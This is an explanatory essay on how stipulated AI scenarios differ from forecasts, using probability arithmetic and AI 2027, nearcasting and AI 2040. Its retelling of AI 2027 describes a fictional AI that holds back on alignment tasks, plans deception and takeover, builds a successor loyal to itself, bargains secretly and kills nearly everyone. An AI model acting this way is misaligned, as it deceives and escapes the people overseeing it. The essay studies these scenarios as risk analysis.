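# Analysing AI risk within a single stipulated scenario: what it shows, how it misleads, and why forecasters disagree about its likelihood

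## What is a stipulated scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A stipulated scenario is a course of events that an analyst assumes for the sake of argument, without predicting that it will happen. In work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the assumed events often run as follows: within a few years a company builds AI that can do the work of its own researchers, that AI speeds up the design of its successors, and within months the newest systems are far more capable than any person. The analyst then asks what would happen next, for example whether the company could keep control of such systems and whether a government could react in time. A forecast, by contrast, estimates how likely the assumed events are.

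Readers often run the two questions together all the same, and the vocabulary makes this easy to do.

### Prediction, projection and scenario

In *Energy Scenarios*, Paltsev notes that people sometimes use "scenario", "projection", "prediction" and "forecast" interchangeably, and uses "forecast" as a synonym for "scenario" in the rest of the paper. Paltsev also reports a stricter usage from the climate scientist Michael MacCracken, in which a prediction is a statement that something will happen, perhaps with a probability attached, and a projection is a statement that something could happen under certain conditions.

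For example, the International Energy Agency's 2015 outlook projected that oil would cost $80 a barrel in 2020 if governments kept to their existing and planned policies, and $55 if they adopted policies strict enough to hold global warming to two degrees Celsius. Neither projection is wrong merely because governments did something else. To fault one, a critic has to show that its condition held but the result did not follow, or that the reasoning from condition to result was bad.

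The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, provides a widely used definition of "scenario". Its *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future state of the world, and adds that it is not a forecast. Under the same definitions, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". A story about the future can therefore become a forecast without any change to its text, if its author or a reader calls it the most likely course.

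Scenarios and forecasts are not entirely separate, because a scenario contains conditional forecasts. *Scenario planning*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that grouping several events into one story implies that if some of them happen, the others probably will too. A critic can dispute that implication without taking a view on whether the story will come true.

### Origins in defence and business

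The magazine strategy+business traces the method to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, an analyst at the American defence think tank RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Planners had almost no real cases to learn from. *The Use of Scenarios*, from Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, recommends scenarios partly as artificial case histories that make up for this shortage, and partly because they force analysts to work through details that they might miss in a more abstract treatment. Kahn and Wiener answer the objection that such stories may have little to do with reality by saying that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". They concede in passing that a scenario may do little or nothing for the possibilities it leaves out, a limitation that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms.

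*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the use of scenarios from thermonuclear war planning to large companies at the end of the 1960s, when corporate planners were losing faith in forecasts that extended recent trends. The best-known case is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners had relied since 1965 on a computerised system that covered the next six years. Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's scenario work during the 1970s, explained the change of method in a magazine article, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He wrote that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which it often does, but they fail at the major shifts, when a company needs them most.

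Accounts differ on whether Shell's scenarios succeeded as predictions. Wack maintained that they let the company foresee the jump in oil prices after the 1973 embargo. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the scenario archives in Oxford, treats his claim as part of a mythology that developed around the method in the 1980s. Even the friendly introduction to Wack's own article credits Shell only with being prepared for a possible crisis, not for its timing.

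Shell's managers also showed how easily people turn scenarios into forecasts. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), American practitioners had come to assign likelihoods to their scenarios and French practitioners focused on what ought to happen, while the Shell team did neither and asked only that a story be plausible. By the mid-1970s the team often presented three scenarios at a time. Managers were tempted to treat the middle one as a best guess, though nobody had ranked them, and from 1989 the planners normally offered two.

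Writers on AI have adopted both the scenario method and the disclaimer that scenarios are not predictions. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors that might shape advanced AI, cut them to nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question. Its staff reduced the resulting 512 combinations to about ten typical futures, which they describe as "not predictive". Others tell one story in detail, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*.

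### The vocabulary of AI forecasting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary widely between authors, so a date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. Transformative AI is AI that affects the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. A system could do that while remaining worse than people at many ordinary tasks, so the two terms do not refer to the same event.

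Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts from a few months to a year or so. The mechanism that people usually have in mind for a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields AI that speeds it up further. These are loose descriptions, and anyone who wants to put a probability on them needs a rule for deciding whether they have come true. The Centre for Future Generations supplies some. It counts AI research as automated when AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, and it counts a takeoff as discontinuous when a leading developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month. A looser threshold would admit more futures and so deserve a higher probability. (Extra detail in a story works in the opposite direction.)

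A person's timelines are a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. Quoting a single date from that distribution causes much confusion. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years and the possibility that AGI never comes. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, falls in 2031, because the total probability is 46% by the end of 2030 and 53% by the end of 2031. This forecaster can call 2028 the most likely year and still think it 75% likely that AGI will arrive after 2028 or never.

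Timelines and takeoff are also separate. Someone may expect AGI only in the 2050s and still think takeoff will take a few months once AGI exists.

### Conditional probability and overall risk

Wack illustrates how firm a conditional claim can be. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, its effects reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. A person can be confident of the whole sequence, given the rain, even if they had no idea the rain was coming.

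Probability theory expresses this with the conditional probability P(D|S), the probability of D given that S occurs. Let S be a scenario and D an AI catastrophe, under some agreed definition of the word. Then

P(D|S) = P(D and S) / P(S),

which is the share of the S futures in which D also happens. P(D|S) is the conditional risk. P(S), the probability that the scenario comes true under a stated rule for what counts as a match, is the scenario weight. The overall risk, P(D), is the probability of catastrophe across all scenarios, and the law of total probability connects the three quantities:

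P(D) = sum over i of P(Sᵢ) × P(D|Sᵢ).

In words: multiply each scenario's weight by its conditional risk, and add up the results.

The law holds only if the scenarios do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Published sets of scenarios rarely meet that condition, since their authors choose them for other reasons. The Centre for Future Generations, for instance, left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. It says the omitted futures are not unlikely. To estimate overall risk from such a set, one would first have to add a category for every other possibility.

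The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. In the fast scenario, AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and takeoff lasts a year or less. In the slow scenario, AGI does not arrive before 2045. The middle scenario covers everything else, so the three include every possibility.

| Scenario | Weight | Conditional risk | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 40% | 10.0% |
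| Middle | 45% | 12% | 5.4% |
| Slow | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| All | 100% | | 16.6% |

In a hypothetical set of a thousand possible futures, progress is fast in 250, moderate in 450 and slow in 300. Catastrophe occurs in 100 of the fast futures, 54 of the moderate ones and 12 of the slow ones, for a total of 166.

In the same count, 100 of the 166 catastrophes occur in fast futures, so the probability that progress was fast, given that a catastrophe happened, is about 60%. People often confuse this with the probability of a catastrophe given fast progress, which is 40%. The claim that most of the danger lies in the fast scenario refers to the 60% figure, and it does not imply that fast progress is likely or that it would probably end badly.

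### What one scenario establishes on its own

Now suppose an analyst has studied only the fast scenario and knows only its weight, 25%, and its conditional risk, 40%. The fast scenario contributes 0.25 × 0.40 = 10% to the overall risk. The other 75% of futures contribute 0.75 × P(D|not S), where P(D|not S) is the risk if the fast scenario does not occur. That risk could be anything from zero to one.

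If it is zero, every future outside the fast scenario is safe and the overall risk is 10%. If it is one, every such future ends in catastrophe and the overall risk is 10% + 75% = 85%. The figure cannot go higher, because in the remaining 15% of futures the fast scenario occurs and people come through it. In general,

P(S) × P(D|S) ≤ P(D) ≤ P(S) × P(D|S) + 1 − P(S).

The range is 1 − P(S) wide, here 75 percentage points, whatever the conditional risk. This is Kahn and Wiener's concession in exact form. Suppose the analyst spends another year on the fast scenario and concludes that its conditional risk is 20% instead of 40%. The range moves to between 5% and 80%, which is just as wide. The analyst can narrow the range only by learning about the other futures, because learning more about what happens inside the scenario just shifts it. If the analyst has not assigned the scenario a probability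 either, a conditional risk of 40% is compatible with almost any overall risk.

Hardly anyone would defend the 85% end of the range, which requires catastrophe to be certain if progress is slower. It seems reasonable to assume that slower progress is no more dangerous than fast progress, since it leaves more time to prepare. The risk outside the scenario would then be at most 40%, which narrows the range for the overall risk to between 10% and 40%. But this assumption is about futures with slow or moderate progress, so it needs its own defence, which more detail about the fast scenario can't provide.

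The lower end of the range is more reliable, because anyone who accepts the scenario's weight and the conditional risk must also accept an overall risk of at least 10%, whatever they believe about other scenarios.

### Disagreements about weight and about conditional risk

The overall risk depends on both the scenario weights and the conditional risks, so people can disagree about it for different reasons. Suppose the table gives Anna's estimates. Boris accepts her conditional risks but expects slower progress, so he gives the fast, middle and slow scenarios weights of 5%, 35% and 60%. His overall risk is 2% + 4.2% + 2.4% = 8.6%. Clara accepts Anna's weights but thinks people would cope with fast progress much better than Anna expects, so she puts the conditional risk in the fast scenario at 10%. Her overall risk is 2.5% + 5.4% + 1.2% = 9.1%.

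Boris and Clara would give nearly the same answer to a survey about overall risk, so they seem to disagree with Anna in the same way, but different evidence would change their minds. The evidence relevant to Boris and Anna's disagreement concerns the speed of AI progress: how fast computing power is growing, how much AI tools already accelerate research, and what bottlenecks might slow the feedback loop. For Clara and Anna, the relevant evidence concerns control and response, such as whether training reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend, and how companies and governments behave when they have months rather than years to decide. Some findings would bear on both disagreements. If AI turned out to be very good at research on its own safety, for example, that might make fast progress both more likely and less dangerous.

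The two disputes are easily confused in debate. A critic who objects that AGI will not arrive by 2030 has given Clara no reason to change her mind about anything she and Anna disagree on, and an author who replies by defending the scenario's internal logic has not addressed how likely the scenario is. The difference would become clear if the fast scenario began to unfold. As evidence for it mounted, Boris would raise his estimate towards Anna's 40%, while Clara's would end near 10%.

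## Which AI scenarios have been stipulated, and what do analysts gain from them?

Some analysts, such as the Centre for Future Generations, study several futures. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five, so that officials can test a policy against each. Others stipulate a single future, but for different reasons, so readers can draw different conclusions from each scenario. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2022 co-led the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed a future close to the present because it is easier to think about. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told the story they found most plausible. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by largely the same team, describes what governments ought to do.

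### Nearcasting

Karnofsky thought that advanced AI might make this the most important century in human history, but he found it hard to say what anyone should do about it, because an action that helps under one theory of events can do harm under another. Urging companies to slow down, for example, helps if the main danger is that people lose control of AI, but may backfire if the main danger is that a reckless competitor gets there first. Choosing between such theories depends partly on how likely AI is to end up with goals its developers did not intend, which is hard to judge for a technology that may be decades away and whose design nobody knows.

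He therefore proposed answering such questions by assuming that transformative AI is developed in a world otherwise much like today's, for instance soon and using methods that AI companies already use. He called this nearcasting, after the "nowcasts" that estimate who would win an election if it were held today.

Karnofsky's own nearcast concerns an imaginary company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to believe that within about a year they can build AI able to automate scientific research. They train it, roughly, by rewarding whatever behaviour human judges approve of across a wide range of tasks, and they can see little of what goes on inside it. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one first. The economy is not yet growing explosively, which Karnofsky defines as more than 30% a year. These details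 let analysts ask fairly definite questions, such as what Magma should do during the months it can wait.

Karnofsky gave several reasons for working this way. Advice for the near case gives analysts a starting point, from which they can ask how the real future is likely to differ and whether the difference changes the advice. Thinking ahead may also do the most good in the near case, because people would have the least time to react. Finally, analysts can repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change as the world does. He hoped to learn something from this, though he said it would not even be a "good" feedback loop.

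He acknowledged that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. He did not think the record of past futurists settles whether people can do it well, partly because they rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. But he left open how an analyst should tell the robust features of a scenario from those too specific to rely on. He compared the distinction to the weather, where one can predict that the world will be warmer in a few decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

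The stipulation also implies a fast takeoff, because if the world still looks like today's when transformative AI is a year away, the change must be abrupt. Karnofsky noticed this and called it a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. He made the assumption for convenience, not because of evidence about the speed of AI progress, so it would be circular to cite the nearcast as a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

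### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that, unlike Karnofsky's nearcast, predicted what would happen in AI over the following five years. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but stopped at 2026 because, as he put it when he announced *AI 2027*, he "chickened out".

The post gained a reputation for accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, it predicted models that write out their reasoning step by step, the use of more computing power on each answer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists some of its errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened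 in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

This record is impressive, but both accounts of it come from people who worked on the sequel, and they chose the hits with hindsight. Many people publish forecasts, and readers tend to remember the ones that came true. The 2021 post also covered years in which people did nearly all the work of improving AI, and it ended before AI would take over much of that work. *AI 2027* is mostly about what happens after that point, so the earlier post's success is only weak evidence that the sequel is accurate.

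### The making of *AI 2027*

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post appeared. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, had written a first draft of the new scenario early that year with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025.

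The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and started again, "many times" according to their preface. They were not aiming for any particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Lifland described the aim in August 2026 in episode *50* of AXRP, an AI safety podcast. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the large questions, such as how far the government would get involved, they wrote what they thought most likely. They then added details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific kind of goals the AI acquires in the story, because nobody can predict such goals with confidence.

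Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have produced a realistic story either, because too little would happen. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step would never include it, but if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland suspects that too little still happens in the team's scenario.

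The website also carries research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, which shaped the story to different degrees. The team did most of the computing-power forecast early and put its figures straight into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. They produced the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as slow, would have required extensive rewriting, so they changed little. Lifland says that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but that otherwise these two supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning. The 2027 date comes from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication his median had moved later, though the team still considered 2027 about the most likely year.

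So a mistake in the timelines model does not refute the story, because the story was not derived from that model. The model also gives the story's date little independent support, because both express the same people's view about timing.

### The story of *AI 2027*

The scenario centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. In 2025 AI agents are useful but unreliable. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.

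The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from greater computing power, which continues to grow at its usual rate. With a multiplier of m, overall progress is therefore about (m + 1)/2 times as fast as usual. That is 2.5 times for a multiplier of 4 and 5.5 times for a multiplier of 10, which Kokotajlo and colleagues round to 2 and 5.

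| Date in the story | State of AI research at OpenBrain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding but is bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at building and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human, and faster | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI dominates research, and the White House takes notice | 25 |
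| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In March the multiplier rises only from 3 to 4, even though OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. The rise is small because research also requires experiments, which take computing power, and because adding coders brings diminishing returns. Agent-3 is also still weak at what researchers call taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running. The later jumps depend on AI acquiring that judgement.

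The multiplier measures relative speed and does not remove the limits on what research can achieve. If human researchers would reach those limits in five to ten years, researchers with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. DeepCent stays close behind OpenBrain, and by September it trails by two months. With AI speeding up research 50-fold, two months of progress equals about eight years at the unaided pace, so people at OpenBrain have reason to see even a brief pause as a serious sacrifice.

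Meanwhile Agent-4 has become misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest statements from ones that only looked honest. OpenBrain's safety researchers find warning signs, none of them conclusive. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, performance on some alignment tasks improves, as if the model had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The story splits when the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

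In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, which AI 2027 defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government. In 2028 America and China, each afraid of the other, open special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and robots. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, but both AIs negotiating its design are misaligned. In mid-2030 the joint system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

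In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside specialists. When the specialists question isolated copies, the copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then trains a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read in English. Safer-1 speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its five closest domestic rivals, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Successive models become safer and more capable. A treaty with China follows, although China's AI is misaligned and strikes a secret bargain. People keep control of the AI through a small committee of executives and officials, and the story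 ends around 2030 with a world government that the United States dominates.

The slowdown is brief. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are very uncertain about all this. They consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and they think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. For the period from October 2027 onwards, they are guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than people in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player.

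### A scenario of what ought to happen

*AI 2027* warns that even its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project released its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The team describes the scenario as what should happen rather than a prediction, and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

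Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The story begins on a path like that of *AI 2027*. By stipulation, America then makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves realistically and tries to thwart America whenever that serves their interests.

The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also trace existing chips, and the team estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. Inspectors from each side then monitor the data centres that hold these chips. The arrangement has a time limit because a country that had hidden the other 1.5% could eventually train dangerous AI on them, though the team calculates that this would take more than a decade. In the early 2030s both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the most gifted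 humans, keep the systems confined to guarded data centres, and put them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

Because the scenario stipulates that America chooses well, it can show at most that good choices would lead to a good outcome. A reader commenting on the project's announcement objected that the story assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it leaves out an obvious alternative, a government takeover of the AI companies. The first objection is about how likely the stipulated choice is, and the project never claimed it was likely. The second is more damaging because it is about what a government worried about AI would actually do. Semafor reported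 a different criticism, from supporters of faster AI development who reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, the plan may be unnecessary, but they have not shown that it would fail.

### Separating consequences from likelihood

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander draws an inference from the order of events in the scenario. If AI research speeds up inside data centres first, superintelligence arrives while factories and regulations are still as they were. Estimates of how fast the economy would then change should therefore consider what a superintelligence could do in a world that has not yet adapted to AI, rather than the effect of slightly better AI on an economy that has. The inference does not depend on the date, and a critic could challenge it by arguing that robotics will advance alongside AI research.

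The two endings of AI 2027 share every event up to a single vote, but comparing them doesn't show how much a vote to slow down would reduce the risk. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible after a vote to continue. The slowdown ending follows what would most likely have happened if people had remained in control, which Lifland describes as conditioning on success. It therefore assumes a good result as well as a vote to slow down. AI 2027 could have included exactly the same slowdown ending even if slowing down worked only one time in ten.

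Readers also missed the separation. According to Lifland, the title helped draw more attention to the date than the team had expected, and some people were annoyed that 2027 was not the team's median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page to explain this. The team was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because on the same page they call the scenario their "best guess" and give predictive accuracy as the goal. Karnofsky's Magma scenario does not have this problem, because it is clearly not a forecast.

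### Turning vague claims into specific ones

The claim that "AI will speed up AI research" is hard to dispute because it could mean almost anything. It is easier to dispute a specific claim, such as that 200,000 superhuman coders would raise the multiplier only to 4 because computing power for experiments is scarce. One critic might say the multiplier would be higher because the coders would find ways to make do with fewer experiments, and another that the scarcity would hold it below 2.

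Specific stories also make it easier to see disagreements that a comparison of timelines alone would miss. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Catastrophe through Chaos* in early 2025. His timeline is close to that of *AI 2027*, with AI able to replace a top researcher in 2027, and he also expects companies to race. But in his story at least three developers stay within six months of one another, the transition to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, and any of several dangers might cause the catastrophe, including war, misuse, a seizure of power by a company or a country, and rogue AI. The two sides could usefully argue about whether one misaligned system would ever have no serious rivals, as is nearly the case for Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

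Alexander hoped that *AI 2027* would at least "get people talking specifics about why they disagree", and to some extent it has. Lifland says that two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger who writes as titotal, found real problems in the timelines model, and that the team adjusted the model in response. But their criticism concerned a supplement, which had equations to check. Fewer people have offered alternatives to the story itself. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by the entries, especially given how much attention *AI 2027* had received. It is much easier to reply that the date is too early than to write a serious rival, which takes a great deal of work, as the team's own drafting history shows.

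### Reaching a wide audience

*AI 2027* received attention that Lifland puts at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thinks a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is more likely to keep people's attention to the end. He also believes that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably understand the danger more clearly than those who came by other routes, though this is an impression that nobody appears to have tested with data.

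It is less certain that such stories reach the people who would have to act on them. In the forum thread *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026), opened the day after the second scenario appeared, one commenter wondered who these documents are for, given how little politicians know or care about the subject. Alexander replied, crediting Kokotajlo with the idea, that Plan A sets a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or loosen safety rules, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A's. This use depends on voters knowing of the scenario, even if politicians never read it.

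### Finding gaps in plans

Working through a story step by step can reveal a gap in a plan. The best example is the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario says this ending was harder to write than the race ending, because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the team spent a while trying to write a version that would still end well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They could not produce one that seemed realistic, because a longer pause required geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to believe. They settled for an ending in which a few months turn out to be enough. Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should, and says the people in the story could not have been very confident of success.

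The team's failure to write a plausible rescue may tell us about the world, or only about what five authors were prepared to believe. There is some reason to think it tells us about the world, since the team wanted the ending to work and could invent any events they liked. An author needs to find only one path to write a plausible catastrophe, but has to consider and reject several before giving up on a rescue after trying for some time. The failed rescue is therefore better evidence than the plausible catastrophe.

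But the authors also judged what counted as realistic, and they had already fixed the starting position. By October 2027 China has stolen a model and trails by two months, while research runs at 50 times its normal pace. Karnofsky gave Magma 6 to 24 months in which to delay, and with that much time OpenBrain would need far less luck. Karnofsky assumed his figure, and the two-month gap in *AI 2027* depends on a fictional theft, so neither is evidence of how much time a real company would have.

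*AI 2040* is a partial test, because most of the same authors managed to write a good ending with a ten-year delay. They changed two things. Governments reach an agreement before the intelligence explosion instead of in the middle of it, and America is stipulated to act wisely. China's consent still had to be believable, and according to Astral Codex Ten the team thinks it is, because China has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats don't discuss a pause until December 2027. Neither side wants to be seen to give in, and the talks produce no agreement.

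The earlier failure therefore supports the claim that these authors can see no credible way to achieve a long slowdown if alignment takes years and governments start to act only when AI is already doing the research and a rival is two months behind. It does not show that a long slowdown is impossible. Critics can still use the result to identify which assumptions to attack, and governments can use it to identify what they would have to do early. The claim would be better supported if people with other views of China, or of how hard alignment is, attempted the same ending and got stuck at the same point. Few good rival scenarios exist, so this check has hardly begun.

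## How probable is a detailed best guess?

A team can publish its best guess about the future and still think it very unlikely to come true. Suppose 995 people each hold one ticket in a raffle and one more person holds five. The best guess about the winner is the person with five tickets, who has a 0.5% chance of winning. A best guess only has to be more probable than each alternative, and a detailed story about AI has many alternatives.

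### The cost of detail

Each detail that an author adds to a story can lower the probability of the whole, but can never raise it. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(A),

because P(B|A) is at most one. People often break this rule in experiments, but it has no exceptions. Small losses also mount up quickly. If a story contains twenty details, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

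In *AI 2027*, the AI systems come to want, for their own sake, things that help with almost any aim, such as resources. Lifland gave this one detail a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, so he could not consistently give the full story more than 20%, even if he were certain of everything else in it.

Which story counts as the best guess also depends on how finely the author divides the possibilities. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of sharing its developers' goals and a 70% chance of being misaligned, made up of seven kinds of misalignment at 10% each. Alignment is then the most likely of the eight possibilities. But an author who first asks whether the AI is aligned will answer no, and will then pick one of the seven kinds of misalignment. *AI 2027* took the second approach, settling the broad questions before the particulars, so "best guess" describes its broad choices better than its complete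 scenario.

The scenario weight of *AI 2027* depends on what would count as its coming true. If a match requires Chinese spies to steal a model in February 2027 and a committee to vote 6–4 that autumn, the weight is close to zero. The same would be true of any story with that much detail, including an accurate history of the next five years written today. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, observed that many concrete details will be unlikely however the world turns out. If a match requires only that AI takes over AI research before 2031 and that superintelligence follows within a year or so, the weight is many times larger. Either rule is reasonable, but people have to choose one before they argue about the number. Otherwise a critic and an author can both be right, because the critic is attacking the committee vote while the author is defending the general trend.

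### The most likely year and the median year

Kokotajlo and colleagues disclosed in the first footnote of *AI 2027* that the story's date was roughly their team's mode, not its median. When the story was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

A forecast that Kokotajlo made in early 2026, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, shows how far apart the mode and the median can be. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work is 2028, yet he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the distribution, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The chance that such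 AI arrives in 2028 itself is therefore at most 17%, because 10% of the probability falls before some point in 2027.

The mode and median differ because the distribution is skewed. The AI did not exist in early 2026, so it could not arrive even five years before Kokotajlo's median, but a stall in research, funding or chip production could delay it for decades. Half of the probability therefore falls within a few years, and the other half is spread over all the time that follows. The AI is much more likely to arrive after 2028 than in 2028, even though no single later year is as likely.

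Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. He imagines a policymaker concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean between three and five.

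The conjunction rule applies to dates as well. Suppose someone rewrote *AI 2027* so that AGI arrived in 2028. If the probability is at most 17% for the year and 20% for the AI's goals, and the two are independent, the new story would be at most 3.4% likely. Adding details such as a spy or a committee would lower that limit further.

The scenario is named after the most likely year, which is a natural choice if the authors explain where it falls in their range, since a story has to happen in some year. An early date can also serve as a warning, because governments may need to prepare for a danger that will probably come later but might come soon. Ord worries about what will happen when the year passes. He writes that most people treat a named year as the moment from which they may complain that the event has not happened, and he expects some of them to dismiss the authors' views for that reason.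 His objection seems right about the title, though not about the story, because far more people see the title than read the footnote in which the authors disclosed the difference.

Press coverage in early 2026 supports Ord's worry. The AI Futures Project had just released a new forecasting model. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the original scenario had treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, that the new model put this in the 2030s, and that superintelligence was now due in 2034. The project objected that The Independent and several other outlets had compared an old mode (a most likely year) with the date the model produces when every input is set to its median value. That date is not a mode, and it can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulations. The project also complained that the articles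 presented the results as Kokotajlo's view, when its website had used Lifland's inputs by default.

The Independent described the delay as about three years, but a reader who compares 2034 with the story's 2027 would get seven. The authors' medians for AGI moved much less. Between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the project assumes, these are shifts of about two and a half and three and a half years. (The dates have since become slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

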